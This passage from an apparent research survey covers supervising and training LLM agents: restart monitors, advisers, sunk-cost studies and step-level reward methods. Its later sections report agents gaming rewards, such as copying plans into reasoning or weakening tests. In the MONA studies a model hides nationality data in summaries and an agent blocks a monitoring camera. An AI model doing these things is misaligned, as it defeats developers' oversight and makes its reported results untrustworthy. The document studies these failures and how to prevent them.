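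The monitor probably detects symptoms of a failing run, such as repeated errors late in the budget, and these results do not show that it can judge strategy. Its input covers only a short stretch of the run, and adding a summary of the run from its first step made its predictions worse in most cases. Its alarms also come late. Shen and colleagues used the same model, harness and step limit, and their restart points came at step 7 on average, well before this monitor starts running.

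### The cost of false alarms

An interrupted run may have been about to succeed. Wang and colleagues measured this by comparing restarted runs with recordings of what the agent had done without interruption. They tested two kinds of restart. A *cold restart* gives the new run nothing from the old one. The other kind offers the new run the code changes from the old one, but none of its reasoning. The reported percentages for Qwen3.6-27B at the 25% limit imply these counts for 500 runs:

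| Result of restarting | Cold restart | Restart with earlier changes |
|---|---:|---:|
| Failures that became successes, of 114 | 23 | 33 |
| Successes that became failures, of 80 | 22 | 7 |
| Net gain | 1 | 26 |

Cold restarts rescued 23 runs and ruined 22. This explains much of the difference from the offline result of Shen and colleagues, who also restarted runs from scratch but assumed no false alarms.

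One can calculate how accurate an alarm must be for a restart to help. Let $q$ be the share of alarms that are right, $g$ the share of failing runs that a restart rescues, and $l$ the share of good runs that it ruins. Restarting helps if $qg > (1-q)l$, or

$$q > \frac{l}{l+g}$$

For cold restarts, $l = 22/80$ and $g = 23/114$, so more than 58% of alarms had to be right, and 59% were. With the earlier changes available, the threshold fell to about 23%. Making restarts less destructive can therefore help as much as making the monitor more accurate.

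The changes are not applied at the start, and the prompt describes them as an unverified lead that the agent may inspect, apply or discard. Wang and colleagues first considered giving the new run a written summary of the old one, but noticed that long summaries drew the agent back into the same faulty reasoning. They also let the old run continue after an alarm until it had gone five steps without an edit, because stopping at once left changes half-finished and ruined 19% of the good runs it interrupted, compared with 9% when they waited.

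This restart raised the success rate from 66.6% to 71.8%, but used 44% more tokens than a single run. A stricter alarm reduced the gain to 3.2 percentage points and the extra tokens to 30%. Two other models gained at most 3 and 4 points. A developer could instead use the extra tokens for more independent attempts, but someone would then have to choose among the results.

### Calling a stronger model or giving advice

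A supervisor can also intervene without restarting. In *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents*, Wei, Ni and colleagues (2026) let a small, cheap model operate a computer and used two small text classifiers to determine when to call a stronger model. One classifier reads the agent's recent reasoning and actions and predicts whether the agent is stuck. If it is, the stronger model takes over from the current state. The other classifier also reads the task and predicts when the agent has completed a meaningful part of it. The stronger model then compares the screen with the one at the last such milestone, and takes over if the agent has drifted from what the user wanted.

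On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, the small model EvoCUA-8B solved 43.3% of tasks alone and 58.2% with help from Kimi K2.5. Kimi alone solved 60.1%, but it cost $0.132 per task, compared with $0.051 for the two models together. Checking at fixed intervals solved fewer tasks than the two models did at $0.051 (55.1%) and cost more ($0.07 per task).

The classifier for stuck agents agreed well with labels from a stronger model (F1 of 91.5%), while the milestone classifier agreed less well (62.0%). Neither figure has been confirmed with human labels. The improvement doesn't prove that the system recovers from poor strategy, since Kimi took about 40% of the steps and may simply have been better at taking them. Still, the milestone check deals with agents that move steadily towards the wrong goal, which a loop detector misses.

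Advice leaves the original agent in charge. *When Agents Go Astray* (2025) introduced SWE-PRM, a process reward model that watches a software-repair run, looks for a set list of typical errors and writes corrective feedback into the agent's context. Wang and colleagues reproduced it with Claude Sonnet 4 as the adviser:

| Agent | Success without advice | Success with advice |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48.2% | 52.4% |
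| Gemma4-31B | 62.2% | 63.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 66.6% | 63.4% |

The advice cost $0.12 to $0.15 per task. It helped the weakest agent about as much as restarting did, but made the strongest one worse. Wang and colleagues suspect that the feedback disrupted the strongest agent's reasoning. Another possible reason is that the adviser was not much better at these tasks than the agent. Before adding an adviser, a developer should test whether it harms runs that were going well.

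### Whether agents cling to failing approaches

People often persist with a failing project because of what they have already put into it. Psychologists call this the *sunk-cost effect*, or *escalation of commitment*. Whether language models do the same seems to depend on how experimenters ask.

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, gave agents questions about fictional people and organisations, a search tool and a small set of documents. Before an agent started, they put ten invented search steps into its history. The steps either followed a trail that never led to the answer or were equally long but neutral. The agent then had 12 tool calls of its own, and counted as having switched if at least one search returned mostly documents from the productive trail.

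Eight of nine models switched less often after the dead end than after the neutral history. The drop was largest for Qwen3-Next, which switched in 100% of trials with no history, 87% with the neutral one and 23.5% with the dead end. For the other seven, switching was 3.6 to 17.4 percentage points lower after the dead end than after the neutral history. Most models still escaped the dead end most of the time. The prompt also told the agent to continue where it had left off, which may have discouraged switching.

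Describing the same earlier work as the agent's own or as someone else's made no detectable difference, whereas in the classic human pattern, people are more reluctant to abandon work they are personally responsible for.

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026) found no sunk-cost effect in gpt-oss-120B. The model read short business scenarios and decided whether to continue a project. Mentioning an earlier investment changed the share of decisions to continue by less than 2 percentage points in every condition, compared with about 35 points in people. But the scenarios stated that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective, whereas the search agents had to discover for themselves that their line of search was unproductive.

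*Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) tested OpenAI's o4-mini on an investment task from the original human research. The model put $10 million into one of two company divisions, learned how that division had done, and then divided another $20 million between the two. After bad results, it gave its first choice only $4.65 million on average. When a predecessor had made the first investment, it gave that division $5.18 million, so responsibility for the first choice slightly reduced the model's further investment.

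Other settings gave the opposite result. When two models had to decide together as equals, 99.2% of discussions ended in escalation, compared with 46.2% when one decided and the other advised. The size of this effect is uncertain because the average investments reported for the two groups don't match the overall average. In another test, the model played an executive who had championed a failing division for over twenty years, and it gave that division 69% of the new money. The executive also owned stock options tied to the division, which is a reason to support it unrelated to past spending.

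These experiments suggest that a long record of one approach can influence what a model tries next, even though models do not usually value past investment for its own sake. If so, reminding an agent to ignore sunk costs may do little. It may help more to state each option's prospects plainly, or to give a fresh run the verified facts without the old reasoning and let it choose. The trouble Wang and colleagues had with written summaries fits this explanation.

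An agent may also repeat a choice simply because it comes first on a list. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026), models chose which potion to learn to brew in a game. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the same potion as in the previous round 93% of the time, although it succeeded in only 7% of rounds. Its most frequent choice was always the first potion on the list, which may explain the repetition. GPT-5 repeated its choice just as often but succeeded in 87% of rounds, so its strategy was reasonable if only success in each round counts.

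### Giving up too early

An agent can also leave an approach too soon. In the table for the bug example, switching after three fruitless reads lowers the agent's chance of success from 0.33 to 0.22. Claude Opus 4.7 made a similar mistake in *Pokémon* when it left caves it could have solved.

Quitting too early is hard to recognise from a run's record, because a run that could still have succeeded can look just like a hopeless one. Evaluators can check this by continuing the run several times from the point where the agent stopped. If a fair share of these attempts succeed within the budget, the agent probably quit too soon.

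Some agents stop because they wrongly believe they have finished. Wei and colleagues found that a sizable share of failed runs by small models ended with the agent declaring the task done. Checking the result against the request might fix this, but more persistence would not.

Setting a review point in advance guards against both faults. If the fallback needs at most $C$ steps, the run can switch as late as step $B - C$ and still be sure to have room for it. In the bug example this is step 7, so the review should come after the first read. The reviewer can then compare the two plans while both are still available, without having to prove that the current one is failing. Before the review, a single disappointing result is not a reason to switch. If it is uncertain how many steps the fallback needs, the review should come earlier.

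## Training agents on judgments of strategy

A supervisor who interrupts a failing run helps only that run. To make the agent choose better plans in future runs, a developer has to turn a judgment of strategy into a reward and decide which parts of a run receive it. Most of the evidence comes from small open models (1.5 to 8 billion parameters) on simulated tasks, so the gains could be quite different for frontier agents.

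### One reward for the whole run

The simplest method gives every step the reward for the final result. In *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which many of these studies use, the agent attempts the same task several times and training compares the attempts. If run $i$ earns $r_i$, each of its steps gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Suppose an agent tries the bug example eight times, with a limit of 30 steps. In six runs it reads the modules one by one (plan A), and three of these succeed. In the other two it writes the test script (plan B), and both succeed. Every step of a successful run gets +0.77 and every step of a failed run gets −1.29. The average is therefore +0.77 for plan B's runs and −0.26 for plan A's, so training makes plan B more likely, although nobody judged either plan.

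This works only if the agent sometimes tries plan B. If it does so in 1% of its runs, only about 8% of groups of eight runs will include plan B. In the other groups, training can only reinforce whichever runs of plan A were lucky. The method also does not penalize waste when every run succeeds. With a limit of 60 steps, all eight runs would earn the same reward, so every step would have an advantage of zero.

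Even so, an agent can learn a lot from this simple reward. In *StraTA*, Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way as a baseline for their own method. Its success rate rose from 42% to 79% on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and from 27% to 72% on WebShop, a simulated online shop.

### Paying for progress

AgentPRM, the process reward model by Xi and colleagues, scores each step for "promise", the chance of success after it, and "progress", the change in that chance since the previous step. If $M_t$ is the model's score for step $t$ and $\hat Q_t$ an estimate of the chance of success, training minimises the average of

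$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(M_t - \hat Q_t\right)^2 + \beta\left[(M_t - M_{t-1}) - (\hat Q_t - \hat Q_{t-1})\right]^2$$

The first term penalises errors in promise and the second penalises errors in progress. The estimates combine the run's final result with the model's own predictions for later steps, so there is no need to restart the agent from every step. A version that used restarts needed 1.9 times as many tokens on WebShop and guided the agent slightly less well.

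Xi and colleagues mainly used the scores to choose among possible actions, but they also trained an agent on them in two simulated environments. Training was steadier and gave better results than with the other reward models they tried. The agent gets credit for abandoning a bad approach if doing so raises the estimated chance of success. But the estimates, like the outcome reward, can favour plan B only if the agent has sometimes made it work.

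A developer who rewards an agent for progress has to choose between rewarding each increase and rewarding the level reached so far. *ViStep-RL* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared the two. Its agents used tools to inspect series of images, stored what they found and answered a question. A program divided each task into subgoals and recorded the dependencies between them. It counted a subgoal as complete only if the agent had valid evidence for it and for every subgoal it depended on.

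With $\Phi_t$ for the share of completed subgoals after step $t$, $n$ for the number of subgoals, and $e_t = 1$ if the step contained an error (0 otherwise), the reward was

$$r_t = \Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1} - \frac{e_t}{n}$$

The full version also gives partial credit for retrieving the right stored records. As in potential-based shaping, an agent gains nothing by losing a subgoal and completing it again. The alternative gives a reward of $\Phi_t$ at every step, so a subgoal completed early keeps adding reward for the rest of the run.

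Suppose a task has four subgoals and ten steps. One agent completes two subgoals in its first two steps and then does nothing. Another completes all four in the last four steps. If the reward at each step is the fraction of subgoals completed so far, the first agent gets a total of $(10+9)/4 = 4.75$ and the second gets $(4+3+2+1)/4 = 2.5$. If the reward is the increase in that fraction, the totals are 0.5 and 1.

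The experiment used a model with 3 billion parameters and the same amount of training for each reward. "Strict success" means that the agent completed every subgoal with valid evidence, including the final answer.

| Reward for progress | Strict success, 500 test tasks | Strict success, 200 further tasks |
|---|---:|---:|
| Increase at each step | 25.8% | 15.5% |
| None, only the charge for errors | 23.8% | 12.5% |
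| Current level at each step | 22.6% | 12.0% |

On the 500 tasks, rewarding increases in progress beat rewarding the level of progress by 3.2 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 1.0 to 5.6. Rewarding the level did no better than leaving progress out of the reward. Rewarding increases beat leaving progress out by only ten tasks, which could be chance, though results on the further tasks also favored rewarding increases.

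The exact dependencies between subgoals seem to matter less. With randomly drawn dependencies, strict success was 24.6%, and with none it was 25.2%.

Chen and colleagues also found that their full method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's strict success to 60.0%, from 48.5% with training on the final answer alone. Part of this gain came from updating only the few most informative actions in each run. When both versions were updated this way, the progress reward raised strict success from 53.5% to 60.0%. In all these tests, the agent learned to complete subgoals that somebody else had written, without ever seeing the list.

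Feedback on a step can also come from what happens right after it. In *OpenClaw-RL*, by Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), a model reads the user's reply or the tool's output after each step and scores the step +1, 0 or −1 several times. The majority score becomes the reward. These scores would miss the fault in plan A, as other step scores do.

The method can also use written criticism. If the user writes "you should have checked the file first", the model turns this into a short hint. Training then moves the agent towards what it would have written if it had seen the hint. A user's comment on strategy can therefore affect training without anyone reducing it to a number.

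### Rewarding a strategy through its runs

An agent that never writes its plan down gives a developer nothing separate to reward. In StraTA, the agent first writes a short strategy and keeps it in view for the whole run. For each task it writes four strategies and tries each one eight times. The actions earn the result of their own run, while strategy $z$ earns the average of its best four results:

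$$R(z) = \text{mean of the best half of } \{r_1, \ldots, r_8\}$$

Xue and colleagues leave out the worst half of the results because a partly trained agent often carries out a good strategy badly. But this rule also drops failures caused by bad luck. In the bug example, plan A succeeds only half the time, but it has a 64% chance of at least four successes in eight runs, which gives it a reward of 1, the same as plan B. Its average reward is 0.86. Averaging all eight results would distinguish the plans better once the agent can carry out both reliably.

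StraTA raised the 7-billion-parameter model's success rate from 79% to 93% on ALFWorld and from 72% to 84% on WebShop, with the same number of runs per task. The model's average score on a set of simulated science experiments rose from 42 to 64. GiGPO, which assigns credit to individual steps without an explicit strategy, reached 91% on ALFWorld.

Here too, the model wrote nearly the same strategy each time, even with settings that make outputs more random. Xue and colleagues therefore had it write 32 strategies and kept the four that differed most in meaning, as measured by a text-comparison model. For a 3-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, this alone raised success from 79% to 88%. It made almost no difference on WebShop, where success went from 64.0% to 64.6%.

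A second addition has the agent review its finished run and flag steps that neither followed the strategy nor helped with the task. Each flagged step carries a penalty of 0.1. Together, the two additions brought the success rate on WebShop to 73%. But the strategy stays fixed for the whole run, so the agent doesn't practice writing a new one when the first turns out to be wrong.

### Subgoals and keeping to the plan

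Diao, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *HIPIF*, let the agent set one subgoal at a time. When it finishes a subgoal, the harness replaces the detailed history with a short record of the subgoal and its result. Each step gets the result of the run plus any penalties:

$$S_t = R_{\text{outcome}} + r_t^{\text{penalties}}$$

Simple rules determine the penalties. The agent loses points if a subgoal mentions an object that isn't there, or if it repeats an action under the same subgoal and gets the same result. In successful runs, it also loses points for a subgoal that ended with a failed action. Another rule enforces the output format. Diao and colleagues penalised only clear errors to leave less room for gaming.

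With a 3-billion-parameter model, the penalties raised success on ALFWorld from 90.3% to 96.1% and shortened the average run from 20.7 steps to 16.5. Most of the overall gain came from the subgoals and shortened history, since success was 73.9% without them. The penalties would not help much with plan A, because the agent reads a different module each time and all the modules exist.

Another approach rewards the agent for following its plan. Qian, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Plan Before Search*, trained agents to divide a question into ordered sub-questions before searching. The plan reward measures how much the wording of each sub-question $p_k$ overlaps with the agent's reasoning $t_k$ at that stage:

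$$S = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \text{F1}(p_k, t_k)$$

The plan reward is 1 if the overlap $S$ is above 0.25, and $S$ otherwise. The agent gets this reward and a reward for correct format only when its answer shares no words with the right one. Otherwise it gets only the score for its answer. This stops the agent from giving a worse answer in order to get a higher reward for its plan.

On questions that need several searches, removing the plan reward lowered accuracy from 37.0% to 35.3% for one model and from 36.9% to 34.4% for another. But the plan reward applies only to runs with a completely wrong answer. Among those runs, an agent gets a higher reward for sticking to its plan than for abandoning it, even though some of those plans were presumably bad.

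Direct training on the plan reward also failed for most of the models in the detailed comparison. One barely varied its outputs and so never found better plans. Another became erratic after about 50 training steps and stopped producing valid output. A third learned to plan only if it had first learned to condense search results. Qian and colleagues then used runs from this third model as training examples for the others before training them on rewards. All 12 models they tested did better with this approach than with a method that had no explicit planning. The average gain was about 4 percentage points, excluding one model on which the other method failed.

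### Training a separate planner

A developer can also train a planner and leave the agent that carries out the plans (the executor) unchanged. EAGLET, the method in *A Goal Without a Plan Is Just a Wish*, rewards a plan for improving the executor's result. Let $n$ be the number of steps without the plan and $m$ the number with it. The reward from one executor is

$$R = \begin{cases}(1+\alpha)^{\,n-m} & \text{if the result is better with the plan}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

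The planner gets the sum of this reward for a strong executor and a weak one. The reward compares each run with an unplanned one because a strong executor may succeed despite a bad plan. When the reward was just the weak executor's result, without that comparison, GPT-4.1 scored 81.5 on ALFWorld, compared with 84.0 for the full method. Across three sets of tasks, the trained planner raised GPT-4.1's average score from 75.5 to 82.2 and GPT-5's from 84.5 to 88.1. GPT-5 also needed fewer steps, averaging 9.4 instead of 11.4 over two of the sets.

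The reward for saving steps does not cover pass-or-fail tasks that the executor already passes without a plan. On these tasks, every plan earns zero, even one that halves the number of steps.

*Encouraging Good Processes Without the Need for Good Answers* (Li, Hu and Wang, 2025) presents RLTR, a method for training a planner that chooses search and coding tools. The method doesn't need a correct answer for each question. An AI judge decides whether the planner's tool calls gathered enough information, and rules subtract points for repeated or faulty calls. A separate model then writes the answer.

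Across 925 runs, the judge's verdicts matched human labels of correctness 74.6% of the time, compared with 65.3% when an AI judge assessed the final answer directly. On 855 questions with known answers, an 8-billion-parameter model got 51.6% right after this training and 45.2% after training on judgments of the whole answer. The planner also learned to use more turns, which is an improvement if the agent used to stop too early. However, the reward favors complete information but not efficiency in gathering it.

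PilotRL, by Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025), uses one model as both planner and executor and revises the plan after each step. The model first learns to follow plans, then to write them, and finally to do both together. In the second stage, DeepSeek-V3 grades each plan from 1 to 5 for correctness, ease of execution and standard form. It also gives each run 2 points for finishing efficiently, 1 for finishing with detours and 0 for failing. The average score over six sets of tasks was 2.8 to 7.1 points higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning, depending on the model.

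### Which skills the rewards reach

| Method | Decomposition | Backtracking | Thrift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome for all steps | If the agent tries a better one | If it leads to more successes | Only through the step limit |
| AgentPRM | If the agent has made it work | Yes, if it raises the estimated chance of success | Only through the step limit |
| ViStep-RL | Only completing given subgoals | Not directly | Charges for errors, not steps |
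| StraTA | Yes, among the sampled strategies | Within a fixed strategy only | Small penalty for useless steps |
| HIPIF | Penalises faulty subgoals | Discourages repeating a failed action | Penalises exact repetition |
| Plan Before Search | Keeping to one, good or bad | Can discourage it | No |
| EAGLET | If the plan improves the result | Not directly | Yes, but only with a better result |
| RLTR | If it gathers more of what is needed | Not directly | Penalises repeated calls |
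| PilotRL | If the AI judge approves | Allows it by revising the plan | Yes, if the AI judge notices detours |

These studies cover backtracking least well. Several of the methods allow a change of plan, but none specifically rewards a timely one. A developer could train this skill by starting some training runs partway through a failing approach, with a limited number of steps left. The outcome would then depend heavily on whether the agent changed course. None of these studies tested this approach to training.

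### How agents can game the rewards

An agent can earn a reward for strategy without having a better strategy. In *Plan Before Search*, the plan reward at first always increased with the overlap between the model's plan and its reasoning, so the model learned to copy its plan word for word into its reasoning. After about 90 training steps, training collapsed and the average reward fell from 0.6 to 0.1. Adding a threshold removed the incentive to copy everything, but an agent can still reach the threshold by repeating a few words from the plan.

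HIPIF's rules have similar gaps. An agent could avoid the penalty for repetition by repeating a futile search under a new subgoal, or write subgoals so vague that they name no missing object. Diao and colleagues don't report either behaviour, but longer or stronger training might produce it.

Training can also raise a grader's scores without improving the plans, as happened with the efficiency of rubric-trained research plans in the study by Goel and colleagues. PilotRL could have the same problem because DeepSeek-V3 proposes plans for training, simulates the environment, grades the runs and scores the final test. If the agent learned to write in a way that DeepSeek-V3 scores highly, this could look like better planning on the test.

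In their survey, Chen and colleagues warn more generally that the signals used to train agents and the signals used to evaluate them may share the same assumptions about what counts as progress. For this reason, RLTR's result on questions with known answers is more convincing than its gain in judged completeness.

Optimising harder against a weak scorer can make results worse. Xi and colleagues had a small model search WebShop under the guidance of a reward model trained only on final outcomes. As the search grew from two partial attempts with two continuations each to eight partial attempts with eight continuations each, success fell from 19.5% to 8.0%. When AgentPRM guided the search instead, success rose from 30.5% to 62.5%. Training optimises against a judge's scores over thousands of runs, so a judge that is good enough to choose among a few finished runs, as Scout does, may not be good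 enough to train on.

Rewards for short runs can favor lucky or careless work. Suppose an unplanned run of the bug example fails after 30 steps, and EAGLET's bonus has $\alpha = 0.2$. A run of plan B that succeeds in 23 steps earns $1.2^7 = 3.6$, while a lucky 9-step run of plan A earns $1.2^{21} = 46$. Averaged over all possible positions of the bug, plan A earns 7.3 and plan B 4.5, so the planner would learn the worse plan. With $\alpha = 0.05$, plan A averages 0.9 and plan B 1.5, so the planner would learn the better one.

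In the experiments on ALFWorld, where runs took only about ten steps, a bonus of $\alpha = 0.2$ gave the best results. Raising it to 1 shortened runs slightly further but lowered GPT-4.1's score from 84.3 to 82.9 on familiar kinds of task. The right bonus therefore depends on how long the runs are.

The same bonus discourages checking. At $\alpha = 0.2$ each extra step divides the reward by 1.2, so a one-step check increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of success by more than a fifth, for example from 0.80 to above 0.96. Subtracting a small fixed penalty per step discourages checking less. If success is worth 1 and the penalty is 0.005, a one-step check increases the expected reward whenever it raises the chance of success by more than half a percentage point. In the bug example, plan B then gets a higher reward than plan A with a limit of either 30 or 60 steps. But however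 small the penalty, the agent will learn to skip checks that prevent damage the final tests can't detect, unless the developer includes that damage in the outcome.

### The case for keeping feedback local

Most of these methods reward earlier steps for later results. This teaches an agent that six steps of writing a test script are worthwhile, but it can also teach the agent to prepare a cheat, such as weakening a test early in the run so that its code passes later.

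Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose breaking this link. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In ordinary reinforcement learning (without discounting), an action gets credit for all the rewards that follow it. In MONA it gets only its immediate reward and an overseer's approval $g$:

$$\text{ordinary: } \sum_{k=t}^{T} r_k \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r_t + g(h_t, a_t)$$

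The overseer may look far ahead when deciding whether to approve a step, but the agent has no incentive to set something up now to collect a reward later. If it weakens a test, that step earns a reward only if the overseer thinks it's a good idea at the time, so the overseer doesn't have to recognise the whole cheat.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three settings:

- A language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write tests that were easy to pass, so its reward rose while its code got worse by an independent measure. With MONA, the tests earned only the overseer's approval, and the model did not learn this trick.
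- A language model summarised loan applications without mentioning nationality and then decided on them from the summary. The reward favoured decisions biased by nationality. Ordinary training taught the model to hide that information in the summary, and MONA prevented this.
- In a small grid world, an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. Ordinary training taught it to block the camera and push in more boxes. The MONA agent pushed in one box and left the camera alone.

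These settings are simple, and two of them have only two steps. They show that the method can block a cheat that agents learn under ordinary training, but not how well it would work over hundreds of steps.

The main drawback is that the agent can learn only plans whose value the overseer can foresee. In the bug example, suppose the overseer thinks there is only a 10% chance that the modules can run separately, when in fact they always can. The overseer would expect plan A to succeed 50% of the time and plan B 40%, and would teach the agent plan A. Training on outcomes would correct this mistake once the agent had tried plan B often enough.

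This loss could be large, because plan reviews often predict results poorly. But the overseer may be able to reduce it by having the agent explain its plan, asking other models to criticise the plan, and running a short trial to settle a doubtful assumption. An overseer may also recognise a good plan that they would never have thought of. The loss may therefore be small for tasks that people understand well.

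The overseer could also learn from past results, but this can bring the original problem back. Suppose a developer uses AgentPRM's estimated chance of success as the approval. If weakening tests has led to high rewards before, the estimate for doing so again will be high, and the agent will learn to do it even though training considers one step at a time. The approval therefore has to come from someone's understanding of why a step is useful, which can draw on experience but not simply on which steps came before a high reward.

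MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within a single step, so the developer has to choose how much work counts as a step. Larger steps let the agent discover more by itself but leave more room for cheating. A reasonable compromise is to train on outcomes within a stretch of work whose result is hard to fake, such as finding a known bug with tests the agent can't edit. The developer can then use the overseer's approval to train choices that affect later stretches, especially any that could change how success is measured.
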